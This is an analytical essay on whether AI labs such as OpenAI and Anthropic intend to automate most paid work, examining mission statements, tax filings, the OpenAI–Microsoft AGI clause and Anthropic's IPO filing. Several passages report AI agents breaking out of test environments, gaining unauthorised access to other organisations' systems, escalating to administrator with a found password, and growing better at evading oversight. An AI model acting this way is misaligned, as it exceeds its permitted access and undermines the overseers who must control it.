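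Physical work, which the Charter's definition covers, is the other large gap. Favaro and Clark say only that they expect robotics "might quickly follow" once AI can improve itself. The view that AI will never outperform an electrician is a serious argument about feasibility, but it isn't evidence that the labs aren't trying.

### Slow institutions

Kapoor and colleagues, who are setting up a research organisation called STABL, accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They disagree with the labs about what happens next, because they think people and organisations change slowly and that this will limit the pace of AI's effects more than the technology will. Narayanan and Kapoor made an earlier version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), where they compared AI to electricity and the internet.

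The 2026 essay charts opinions on two axes: how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take the obstacles to using it. Many AI chief executives take only the potential seriously, and so do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who think slowing the technology is the main way to stay safe. People in the opposite corner treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want AI to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues want more people to take both the potential and the obstacles seriously.

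Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Optimists say that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases, and sceptics answer that clinical trials take years however quickly AI finds new drugs. As an invented illustration, suppose a drug takes two years to discover and eight to test. Making discovery instantaneous would cut the total from ten years to eight. Halving the total would also require cutting the trials to five years. Kapoor and colleagues think the sceptics are right about the obstacle but end their analysis too soon, because regulators could change how trials work.

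Anthropic largely concedes the point. Favaro and Clark write that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use or hold elections early, and that most people will feel change only as fast as the bottlenecks allow. Anthropic already has one such bottleneck, because Claude now writes code faster than its engineers can review it. But Favaro and Clark think organisations may get better at finding and removing bottlenecks, and that a company of 100 people can increasingly do the work of 1,000. This suggests a reply to Kapoor and colleagues, which is that slow institutions hold back established firms more than new ones, and that a firm that starts with AI and few employees can take customers from one that is still reorganising. The reply is weaker in medicine or law, where a newcomer needs the same licences as everyone else.

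Huang adds that a task is not a job. A software engineer's task is writing code, but the purpose of the job is solving problems, and he thinks companies will want far more code as it gets cheaper. How much demand must grow to maintain employment depends on how much of the job AI does. If AI does 90% and the worker's share takes as long as before, each worker can produce ten times as much, so demand must rise tenfold. At 99%, it must rise a hundredfold. Huang thinks the world needs a trillion lines of code where others assume a billion, and that thousandfold difference would cover either case. But if AI does the whole job, which is what Mechanize is trying to achieve, no increase in demand will preserve employment.

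All this is mainly about timing, since AGI in the Charter's sense could exist for years before hospitals and law firms adapted to it. For the same reason, a low unemployment rate is weak evidence about whether the labs will succeed. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) cites a US rate of 4.3% against people who say AI will eliminate all jobs. A lab that expects to reach AGI in a few years would also expect low unemployment today.

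### Science fiction and wishful thinking

Some people reject the claims because they sound like science fiction. Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, thinks it rational to be anxious about AI, but found the alarm of early September absurd. When one popular account described how OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and carried out a hack, he dismissed it as sci-fi. Matthew Butterick, a lawyer representing plaintiffs in eight AI copyright cases, writes of a "Skynet fallacy", named after the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. Butterick (2026), in *Big AI to humanity*, objects that such scenarios give people something to fear without pointing to any realistic policy. Yet he thinks it plausible that an AI system could hack its way out of its container, and says this is already happening.

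Bender explains why the resemblance to fiction is so strong. Thinking machines appeared in stories long before anyone built a computer that could hold a conversation, and engineers who talk about them draw on what audiences remember from those stories. This is a good reason to distrust vivid details, since novelists choose details for drama, but a poor reason to dismiss the automation of work such as invoice processing, which doesn't require a conscious or malevolent machine.

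Another possible explanation for disbelief is that people don't want the claims to be true. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens suspects that Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, and admits to wanting it too. In *The left is missing out on AI*, Kagan-Kans (2026) thinks the political left has convinced itself to treat AI as "something to hate, to mock, and to ignore". But the left is divided. Two days before Seymour's article came out in Jacobin, The Nation, another left-wing magazine, published Futrelle's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026), which urged readers to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation.

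An argument can be popular because of wishful thinking and still be right, so the reason for its popularity has no bearing on any of the four claims.

### Taking the labs at their word

Other observers take the claims at face value. The labs have said what they want to build, they have the money and staff to attempt it, and people who work there expect it to succeed. In February 2026, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, predicted that AI would reach human-level performance on "most if not all professional tasks" within 12 to 18 months, according to Newport's *Why Isn’t AI Taking Our Jobs*.

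What insiders say when no investor is listening is better evidence. The journalist Jasmine Sun has attended parties and conferences with Silicon Valley's AI researchers and interviewed many of them off the record. When she asked what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old, almost all of them said they had no idea and didn't expect many jobs to be left, according to Zershaaneh Qureshi's introduction to an interview with her. An engineer who was only repeating the company's pitch would have little reason to sound so gloomy in private.

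The labs are also automating their own work first. Favaro and Clark expect Anthropic's engineers to stop writing code entirely and review it instead, and they write that the human role is narrowing at each step of AI development. For now this is mostly augmentation, because people still set the goals and check the results. But the labs predict the same change for everyone else, and they can see most clearly in their own work whether it succeeds.

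Even hostile critics accept much of this. Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026), in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, describe a subculture in the industry that "fervently believes" it is building a machine god. They think the belief is foolish but sincere. The two sides are therefore closer on the aim than on the other three claims.

Intentions and money are weaker evidence for the other three, and researchers who socialize with one another may share the same mistakes. It is also unclear which of a lab's statements to believe. Amodei has predicted the loss of half of entry-level office jobs, but he has also said that if AI does 90% of the work, people will do the remaining 10% and become vastly more productive.

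Believing the labs too readily can also do harm. Huang worries that a forecast will put graduates off software engineering in a country that turns out to need more engineers than ever. They would have given up a career because of a wrong prediction, even if the person who made it was sincere.

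## How the wording has changed, and for which audience

OpenAI has described its purpose differently over the years and to different readers. In 2018 it defined AGI as machines that outperform people at most paid work. In June 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, co-wrote a post rejecting a future in which AI automates everything. OpenAI may have changed its goal, changed only how it talks about the goal, or explained what it had meant all along. The order of the texts and the intended readers of each can help distinguish these explanations.

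### Empowerment before 2026

When OpenAI launched in December 2015, it called itself a non-profit research company with no need to make money (OpenAI, 2015). Its launch post said AI should be "an extension of individual human wills", which sounds like a promise to augment people. The same post predicted that AI would, in the extreme case, reach human performance on "virtually every intellectual task". The founders apparently saw no conflict between a tool that serves a person and a system that can do any mental work a person can. They were also recruiting. They hoped their goal and structure would matter most "to the best in the field", and promised to encourage researchers to publish.

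OpenAI's website does not fully match what it announced that day. In the press release reproduced in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), OpenAI wanted AI distributed as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". The web page now has only "as possible". OpenAI may have edited the post later, or the two versions may have differed from the start.

OpenAI's Charter introduced the comparison with paid work in 2018, but by February 2023 the company was also using a definition without it. *Planning for AGI and beyond* defines AGI as systems that are "generally smarter than humans". In it, OpenAI hoped that AGI would be "an amplifier of humanity" and listed job displacement among the questions society would face. By April 2024, OpenAI's website had the same definition but described the plan more confidently. The Charter's "will attempt to directly build" AGI had become "We are building safe and beneficial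 AGI" in *Our vision for the future of AGI*.

In *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025), OpenAI wrote that the "north star" should be helping people achieve their goals. It also warned that the economic transition might be very difficult and that the "fundamental socioeconomic contract" might have to change. OpenAI has used the language of empowerment since its founding. In 2026 it added an explicit denial that it wants to replace people.

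### "Safely" and the tax returns

OpenAI's non-profit parent also has to describe its mission on a form it files every year with the US tax authority, the IRS. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, points out that an officer signs the form under penalty of perjury and that the IRS can use the description to judge whether the organisation still deserves its tax exemption. He collected the wording for every year from 2016 to 2024.

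| Tax year | What OpenAI sets out to do | Wording on safety | "Unconstrained by a need to generate financial return"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2020 | "advance digital intelligence" | "help the world build safe AI technology" | Yes |
| 2021 | "build general-purpose artificial intelligence" | "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" | Yes |
| 2022–2023 | the same | the same, plus AI that "safely benefits humanity" | Yes |
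| 2024 | "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" | None | No |

Alnoor Ebrahim, a management professor at Tufts University, spotted the last change and noted in *Does AI serve society or shareholders* that it coincided with OpenAI's conversion into a more profit-seeking business. Gioino (2026) reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that the company had "finally removed the word 'safely' as a core value".

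OpenAI did delete "safely" from the mission line of its tax form, but this is weak evidence that it cares less about safety. "Safely" had been in that line for only two years, although "safe" had been there since 2016. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 still contains the phrase "safely benefits humanity" a page later, in its description of the board's safety committee. The new mission line also repeats the Charter's mission sentence, leaving out the definition of AGI, and that sentence never contained "safely". The change brought the tax form into line with the wording OpenAI had used publicly since 2018.

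The same edit removed the phrase about financial return. That removal got less attention, but it is more closely connected to the restructuring, since Altman signed the form in November 2025 under the organisation's new name, the OpenAI Foundation.

None of these lines mentions work or jobs. In its returns for 2021 to 2023, OpenAI described building general-purpose AI as its mission, even though its Charter over the same years described this as only a means to its mission. One of those returns gives the mission as "to build general-purpose artificial intelligence".

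### The promise to help a rival

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on April 26, sets out five principles but does not mention the promise in OpenAI's Charter to stop competing with, and start helping, a like-minded rival that is close to AGI. Euronews (2026) compared the two documents and reported that OpenAI "will no longer step aside".

That goes further than the evidence. Altman omitted the clause from a new document, but on June 24, two months later, OpenAI still had the Charter on its website with the clause and its trigger intact. Altman's post doesn't mention the Charter, let alone withdraw it. In his fifth principle, he promises to be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change", so dropping the clause without saying so would have broken that promise on the day he made it.

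A clause can stay on a company's website without influencing what the company does. In a policy agenda for lawmakers published on June 3, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the five new principles guide its work. The closest they come to the old promise is an expectation that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. This could involve a pause, but it doesn't oblige OpenAI to stop competing or to help a competitor succeed.

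The Charter's promise to assist a rival close to building AGI was always easy to escape. Suppose OpenAI privately thought that Anthropic had a 60% chance of building AGI within two years, which would meet the Charter's typical trigger of a better-than-even chance. OpenAI could still answer that it expected to get there first, or that Anthropic's values differed from its own, and no outsider has the power to overrule it. Even if OpenAI accepted that the clause applied, it left the terms of any assistance to "case-by-case agreements". The clause is therefore relevant mainly to whether OpenAI will keep the promises attached to its mission, and much less to whether it wants to build AGI, since it made the promise while announcing that it would try.

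### What OpenAI wrote in 2026

The term "AGI" appears twice in Altman's *Our principles* and 12 times in the Charter, which is about half as long. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had "rhetorically defused" AGI, and suggested that the company's stand against concentrated power might be a response to political pressure and looming regulation. The day after Altman's post, OpenAI and Microsoft announced contract terms under which payments no longer depend on technological progress (Willison, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, 2026).

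The number of times "AGI" appears in a post is a poor measure of ambition. Altman wrote in the same post that OpenAI's goal was to put "truly general AI", another term for AGI, in as many hands as possible. Six weeks later he and a colleague used "AGI" six times in a post of similar length. The April post also had other purposes. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* points to Altman's defence of business decisions that he admitted "look weird", such as buying huge amounts of computing power on relatively small revenue. That passage addresses investors' doubts as much as voters' fears.

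Altman was blunter on X that spring. According to Neowin's *Sam Altman says OpenAI doesn't want to replace you with AI*, he wrote that OpenAI wanted to "augment and elevate" people and was not building "entities to replace them". He thought "jobs doomerism" was probably wrong in the long term because people would find new and more fulfilling work. But he also described a future in which people who don't want to work hard can still have an "amazing life of prosperity". For large numbers of people to stop working hard without becoming poorer, machines would have to do much of the work, so part of Altman's reassurance depends on the automation he was playing down.

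*Built for broad benefit*, published on June 8, is the longest statement of the new position (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote it for a general audience and began with the arrival of electricity in a rural American town in the 1920s. "Entirely automating everything is not the future we want," they wrote, because it would be unfulfilling and dangerous. People would set the direction and apply judgement, and one of their main long-term roles would be "deciding what is worth doing".

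This rules out very little. The Charter's definition concerns most work, and a company can reject automating all work while still automating 95% of it. Deciding what is worth doing may not employ many people either. In an imaginary firm of 100, five people choose the projects and 95 carry them out. If AI takes over the work of the 95, people still decide what is worth doing, but the firm needs only five of them.

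In the same post, Altman and Pachocki say OpenAI's three main goals are to speed up the economy, give everyone on Earth "a personal AGI", and build "an automated AI researcher". AI research is a well-paid profession, so the last goal is a plan to automate some economically valuable work. They add that the system should remain steerable and "connected to people", and that they expect AI to do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research "in tandem" with its researchers. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* contrasts this with the previous autumn, when OpenAI was aiming for a fully autonomous researcher. The newer wording moves towards augmentation, but Altman and Pachocki also write that the system should "increasingly automate" research, and they name no point at which that automation should stop.

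Voters and investors could both read the June post. Investors had no reason to object to the sentence about automating everything, since it leaves OpenAI free to sell software that does nearly any job. But the goal of an automated researcher would hardly reassure a reader worried about automation. By Farrell and Gibbons's reasoning about public statements, that goal is therefore more believable than the sentence about automating everything.

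By the autumn, OpenAI's emphasis had moved from jobs to control. In September it wrote that fully autonomous self-improvement was not yet happening, and that OpenAI and others should not pursue it "unless and until it can be done safely". On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they give human empowerment as the reason both for limiting AI and for continuing to build it.

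*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wrote it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. OpenAI proposed measuring progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and letting labs pass each threshold only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. It did not say where the first limit should be or who would enforce it. OpenAI argued that labs should share the rules so that cautious ones don't fall behind, whereas in its Charter it had offered to drop out of a race by itself.

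"Empowerment" in this text concerns who controls the future, not who has a job. A country's citizens could vote on everything its machines do while most of them have no paid work. A limit on how far AI may exceed people still allows AI to exceed them, and AI within that limit might already outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI could therefore adopt the November proposal and still build AGI as its Charter defines it.

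### Altman and Amodei on jobs

Altman's personal remarks go back further than OpenAI's texts. Noah Smith's May 2026 essay on Noahpinion, *AI's big messaging pivot*, collects several of them. In 2014 Altman warned of "a new idle class" and discussed a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, as a remedy. In 2021 he wrote that the price of many kinds of labour "will fall toward zero". By 2024 he had "no fear that we'll run out of things to do", even if they wouldn't look like real jobs to people today. In 2025 he expected people to find "new ways to be useful to each other".

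The tone changed more than the substance. Altman could have believed all four statements at once, because people whose labour sells for almost nothing could still be busy all day, with a basic income making up for the lost pay. In the spring 2026 post he went further, describing what OpenAI was trying to build as well as what he expected to happen.

Altman had also changed his mind about how quickly AI would cause disruption. In an August interview reported in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026), he said he had expected "much more disruption" soon after GPT-4 came out in 2023. He had assumed that companies would reorganise almost as fast as the models improved, and underestimated how long they need to change their software, budgets and staff responsibilities. This gives him an honest reason to sound calmer about the next few years, but it isn't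 evidence of what will happen once companies have caught up.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave the opposite message for much of this period. He predicted the loss of half of entry-level office jobs and, according to Neowin, repeatedly said that AI was six to twelve months from writing nearly all code. Smith thinks Anthropic regards AI progress as inevitable and sees itself as warning society to strengthen its welfare state in time. He argues that most people believe society can choose whether to develop AI, and so hear the warning as a threat from the man developing it.

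Amodei later softened his forecasts about jobs, but he remained the more alarmed of the two about safety. On the day of OpenAI's November proposal, he called for a "speed limit" on AI. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Delaying a model is a bigger sacrifice than publishing an essay, and OpenAI had reported a similar one. According to Constantin, it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a closed test environment. Both pauses are evidence about how the companies treat safety, but neither company gave up any project because it would put people out of work.

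### Polls and competition

Smith's first explanation for the change in Altman's message is that AI had become unpopular. Polls showed Americans turning strongly against it, politicians of both parties were looking for ways to respond, and people in Washington and the industry had begun to talk about nationalising the labs. A company negotiating with the government then would not want a reputation for destroying jobs. Altman himself objected to how other AI chief executives sounded, calling them "tone-deaf" for declaring that their technology would take people's jobs.

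The other explanation is that OpenAI was competing with Anthropic. Smith thought Anthropic had recently overtaken OpenAI in revenue and valuation, though he noted that outsiders can't compare private companies precisely. If the public thought Amodei was promising to replace them, OpenAI could present itself as the lab that wanted to help them. Altman's August interview is consistent with this. He criticised people so nervous about AI's risks that they would "trade off a lot of liberty for safety", which SiliconANGLE took as a veiled reference to Amodei.

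Both explanations are plausible, but they would lead to much the same wording, so it's impossible to tell from the texts which mattered more. Both also explain the denials of 2026 better than the optimism of 2024, which came before the events Smith describes.

The industry's new case for optimism is that in the short term AI creates new tasks and, as Huang argues, more demand for the work it makes cheaper, while in the long term people keep earning money because customers will pay for a human being. The economist Alex Imas, whom Smith quotes, expects lasting jobs in fields such as nursing, teaching and live performance, where the person is part of the product. Smith has doubts, having seen passengers pay extra for a driverless taxi to avoid dealing with a driver. Even if Imas is right, the labs wouldn't have to build anything different, because people could keep these jobs even if machines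 did them better.

### Which reading fits

Of the possible explanations for the new wording, a change of goal is the hardest to support. The mission to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity appears in the tax form signed in November 2025, the April principles and both of the June texts. OpenAI still intends to build AGI, and now also aims to give one to everybody. It has scaled back one particular goal, from building a fully autonomous researcher to building one that works in tandem with people, but The Decoder leaves open whether the reasons were technical or social. If OpenAI merely found full autonomy harder than it expected, it has changed the timing but not the aim.

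There is a stronger case that the new wording is a clarification, but it has problems. The Charter never called for machines to take people's jobs, and OpenAI was already describing AI as an extension or amplifier of people in 2015 and 2023, when it had less reason to worry about polls. On this reading, critics added the idea of replacement themselves. But Altman had raised the prospect of an idle class and almost worthless labour years before those critics did much to publicise it, and "highly autonomous systems" is a strange description of a tool. A clarification should also make the aim more precise, yet the June post is consistent with planning to automate either a fifth of paid work or nearly all of it.

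The evidence best fits a change of message, since OpenAI kept its mission and its most ambitious projects while denying the implication that frightened people. This need not have been dishonest. Altman seems to have become more hopeful about jobs by 2024, and he may have been glad to emphasise a view he already held. But the reassurance should barely change an outsider's estimate of what OpenAI is trying to build, because a company that still intended to automate most work would also have had strong reasons to publish it.

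Smith also suggests that the message might eventually change the goal. He expects many researchers to keep privately believing that AGI will make people obsolete. But if they keep repeating that AI is a tool for humans to use, some may come to believe it, or at least look for ways to make it true. The economist Daron Acemoglu wants society to steer AI towards technologies that complement workers. Smith doesn't think society can do this, because nobody can dictate the economic value of a technology before it exists. He thinks researchers could do it by working on things that people can't already do, instead of copying what people already do.

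A lab that announces AGI as its goal to attract investors can end up with a staff who want to build it. In the same way, a company that advertised for people who wanted to augment workers might gradually fill up with them. But it would be working against a strong financial incentive, since customers will usually pay more for software that finishes a job than for software that needs an employee beside it. OpenAI's automated researcher would be an early place to look for this effect. If Smith is right, OpenAI should keep designing it to work with human researchers even after it can work without them.

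## What labs tell investors in contracts and filings

OpenAI can reassure voters in one post and promise an automated researcher in another, and nobody can sue it over the inconsistency. But US law lets investors claim damages from a company that misled them when selling them shares. Before an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, a US company must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), usually on Form S-1, and a false statement in that document can cost billions of dollars.

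### What a false statement costs

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who bought shares in the offering sue if the registration statement contained an untrue statement of a material fact, or left out a material fact that readers needed to avoid being misled. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would care about it. The buyers don't have to show that the company lied on purpose or, usually, that they read the document. The company has almost no defence if the statement was false. Its directors, the executives who signed and the banks that sold the shares are also liable, unless they can show they checked with reasonable care.

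Suppose a lab sells shares at $83 after falsely stating in its S-1 that its software already handles most customers' legal work without a lawyer. The truth comes out and the price falls to $50. Each buyer can claim up to $33 a share, and the lab can reduce that only by proving that something else caused part of the fall. On 980 million shares, the number in Anthropic's offering, total damages could reach about $32 billion.

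A blog post carries less legal risk. Investors in a private company can sue over a false post, but they have to prove that the company deceived them knowingly or recklessly and that they relied on the post. A student who gives up on a law degree because of it has no claim under securities law.

The sentence about legal work therefore meets Spence's condition for a useful signal, because liability for false facts could ruin a dishonest lab that wrote it but poses almost no risk to an honest one. But the law is more lenient about other kinds of statements.

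Since 1995 a "safe harbour" has protected companies already on the stock market from private lawsuits over forecasts if they attach meaningful warnings, or if investors can't prove that the company knew the forecast was false. Congress excluded IPOs, so a lab takes a bigger legal risk by putting a forecast in its IPO filing (the S-1) than by making it a year after listing. That gives its lawyers a reason to keep dates for AGI out of the filing. Judges can still dismiss a suit over an IPO forecast that came with specific warnings. Buyers also have only three years from the offering to sue under Section 11, so someone who bought shares in a 2026 IPO can't wait to see whether a prediction about 2030 comes true before suing.

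In 2015, the Supreme Court considered when a company is liable for opinions in its registration statement. Omnicare, a pharmacy company, had written that it believed its contracts were legal. The court held that a sincere opinion isn't an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong, but that Omnicare could still be liable if it didn't hold the opinion or left out facts that undercut its basis for it. Under the same rule, a lab that writes "we believe" has to hold that belief and disclose such facts, but the belief doesn't have to prove correct.

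Courts also dismiss claims based on puffery, which is language too vague or promotional for a reasonable person to rely on. In 2019 a federal appeals court ruled that statements about integrity in the health insurer Cigna's code of ethics were puffery. Courts would probably treat a promise to benefit all of humanity the same way.

| Hypothetical sentence in a lab's S-1 | When the lab is liable | What outsiders learn |
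|---|---|---|
| "Our models write 80% of our code." | If it is false, even by mistake | A good deal about the present |
| "We believe AI will do most office work by 2030." | Mainly if executives don't believe it, or hide evidence against it | Something about what executives believe |
| "AI could cause mass unemployment." | Rarely, since a warning usually protects the company | Little |
| "We exist to benefit humanity." | Almost never | Almost nothing |

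The SEC has already acted against companies for "AI washing", or exaggerating what their AI does. Presto Automation told investors that its voice system for drive-through restaurants eliminated the need for human order-takers. In January 2025 the SEC found that people, many of them abroad, had stepped in on the vast majority of orders. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings, and the SEC ordered it not to commit further violations but did not fine it. In March 2024 Delphia, an investment adviser, paid $225,000 to settle charges that it had advertised AI trained on its clients' data when it had no such system.

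Both cases concerned what a product already did, which the SEC could verify by checking who was taking the orders. Neither is a precedent for punishing a company that announces a plan to automate most work and then fails. The penalties were also tiny for a large lab, so the threat of shareholder lawsuits probably does more to keep its filings accurate.

### What Anthropic put in its S-1

Anthropic made its S-1 public on October 26, 2026, and amended it on November 2. SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed in June, and people now expect OpenAI to follow in 2027, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

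The cover page of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) repeats the purpose stated on the company's website, which is to develop AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This purpose has some legal force because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must also consider the people its conduct materially affects, although few people have standing to enforce these obligations. The stated purpose doesn't mention work, so it would permit Anthropic to automate every job in the economy or to build only tools for researchers, as long as its directors could defend the choice as responsible.

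Those directors answer mostly to the Long-Term Benefit Trust and Anthropic's seven co-founders, not to ordinary investors. The Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can elect and remove a majority of the board. The co-founders control a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He expects the founders to run Anthropic as long as enough of them stay, and thinks the Trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety.

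This structure makes Anthropic's aim more durable, because nobody can take control of the company by buying shares on the stock market and then change that aim. The risk that the aim will change now lies mainly with seven people. The structure does little to reassure someone worried about whether automation will benefit people, since those affected by it have no vote.

The most informative part of the filing is Anthropic's statement that its models write "a large and growing share of our code" and do more and more of its research (quoted in Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). Anthropic included it to warn that a misbehaving model could sabotage the company's software or its safety research. But it is also a factual claim about the automation of skilled, well-paid jobs, and Anthropic is liable if it is false. Favaro and Clark had made a similar claim in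 a June blog post, which put the share of code at "more than 80%". The S-1 gives outsiders a reason to trust the general trend, though "large and growing" is much harder to disprove than a specific figure.

As Mowshowitz reads it, the core of the business plan Anthropic presented to investors is "closing the loop", meaning that AI does the work of building better AI. By his account, Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. OpenAI's June post described the same goal more softly, as an AI researcher that works "in tandem" with people. Anthropic's version is good evidence of its aim because it risks opposition from regulators and from anyone frightened by self-improving AI. It shows that Anthropic intends to automate AI research and thinks rivals are trying to do the same, but it doesn't show that Anthropic intends to automate other kinds of work, such as nursing.

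### Warnings that bind nobody

The risk factors in Anthropic's IPO filing, which list what could go wrong for investors, run to 69,800 words. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, compares this with 15,600 words in Meta's filing and 50,400 in that of Quantinuum, a quantum computing company. Anthropic warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It adds that some people inside the company share this concern, that its models are getting better at evading oversight, and that losses from a disaster might exceed what the whole insurance industry could pay. It also acknowledges that pressure to build the best model could cause capabilities to "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures.

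In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Bhaskar Chakravorti (2026), a dean at Tufts University, writes that job displacement appears in the filing only as a possible cost to Anthropic. For example, displaced workers might vote for a tax on AI. He also notes that the company mentions people relying too heavily on AI only once, in passing, and never mentions workers losing their skills. He wants Anthropic to publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", covering harms to everyone else. He complains that its existing reports on its public benefit describe effort rather than results.

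Listing a risk does not oblige Anthropic to do anything about it. Section 11 suits usually allege that a company failed to disclose something, so lawyers advise clients to list every danger they can think of. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, as saying that sprawling lists are common. Even a lab that privately thought extinction was nonsense would have a good legal reason to include the warning, particularly if its chief executive had talked about extinction in public.

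Mowshowitz makes the opposite complaint, that Anthropic played the danger down. He found that it mentions existential risk only briefly and impersonally, and treats most problems of controlling AI as ordinary engineering. Nolan reports that Amodei puts the probability of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%. A warning that AI "could" be catastrophic is accurate whether the probability is 25% or one in a million. Readers can therefore infer little about how worried Anthropic is from the section's length or wording.

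Investors learn more from warnings about things that have already happened than from long lists of things that could happen. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests, and that one had used a password it found to become an administrator. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Alphabet, Google's parent, for continuing to warn of security problems in general terms after Google had found a real one in its social network. A company that knows about an incident therefore has to be careful about calling it hypothetical.

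None of this put buyers off. On November 10, Anthropic and some existing shareholders proposed to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each (Anthropic, 2026). Eight days later, Anthropic set the price at $83 and increased the number of shares to 980 million. *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that this valued the company at $1.5 trillion. The sale raised $81.3 billion, and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* reports that it beat the $75 billion record SpaceX had set in June. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares closed at just over $97 on November 19, their first day of trading, up 17% even as US stock indexes hit seven-month lows.

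### The clause that put a price on AGI

OpenAI and Microsoft went further than any filing by making money depend on whether OpenAI reached AGI. Microsoft's first investment, $1 billion in 2019, gave it rights to use only OpenAI technology that fell short of AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI, using the Charter's definition, and the licence would not cover anything from then on. OpenAI said this would protect its mission by preventing any commercial partner from controlling a technology meant for everyone.

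The clause gave OpenAI an incentive to declare success, because doing so could free it from Microsoft, its largest investor. Microsoft had the opposite incentive. The Charter doesn't define "most" or "outperform", so each side could have defended its position for years.

The Information, a technology news site, reported in December 2024 that the two companies had agreed on a financial test for AGI the year before. Under the contract, OpenAI would have AGI once its systems could generate the maximum profits its early investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year at the time.

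This test is easier to apply than the Charter's, but it measures how much money AI makes rather than what it can do. A chatbot paid for by advertising could eventually make $100 billion without outperforming people at most jobs, and a system that outperformed everyone at everything might make nothing if rivals released equally good ones at the same time. In a February 2025 podcast, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called AI companies' announcements of their own AGI milestones "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and proposed looking for economic growth of 10% a year instead.

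In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote their contract so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Less now depended on the panel's decision, because Microsoft secured rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, including any built after AGI. But OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel confirmed AGI. The companies did not announce a test for the panel to apply.

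The panel never had to rule. Under the April 2026 terms, OpenAI's payments continue until 2030, up to a total cap, regardless of what its technology can do.

A hypothetical example shows roughly what the clause OpenAI gave up could have been worth. Suppose OpenAI has revenue of $100 billion a year in 2029 and 2030 and owes Microsoft 20% of it, the share reported in the press. A finding at the end of 2028 that OpenAI had reached AGI would have ended those payments and saved it $40 billion. If OpenAI saw a 50% chance of such a finding by then, the clause was worth about $20 billion to it. A company that thought AGI was decades away would have valued the clause at close to zero.

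OpenAI received other things in return, including the cap and more freedom to sell through Microsoft's competitors, so the deal doesn't necessarily mean it has stopped expecting AGI soon. It may also have doubted that any panel would agree on a verdict, or that Microsoft would accept one without a court fight. The companies haven't published enough of the contract for outsiders to tell which explanation is right.

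Both companies took AGI seriously enough to bargain over it for seven years, which is some evidence that the aim is real. It is stronger evidence that the Charter's definition of AGI is too vague to settle a dispute. The companies replaced that definition with a profit target, then with a panel, and finally agreed on a calendar date and a sum of money, which both could verify.

OpenAI had also warned its investors that they might not make money even if it succeeded. In the investment agreement for its profit-making arm, set up in 2019, OpenAI advised them to think of their investment "in the spirit of a donation" and warned that it might be "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world". The second warning helped protect OpenAI legally, because investors who lost everything could hardly claim they had not been told. But it would be odd for a company to write this if it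 regarded AGI as a slogan for raising money.

### A market of $30 trillion

In August 2026 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed people, reported that Anthropic expected to tell investors its total addressable market was more than $30 trillion. The term means the annual revenue a company could in theory earn if it won its whole market. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic wants investors to believe its 'total addressable market'*, compares the sum to the entire US economy, or about a quarter of the world's.

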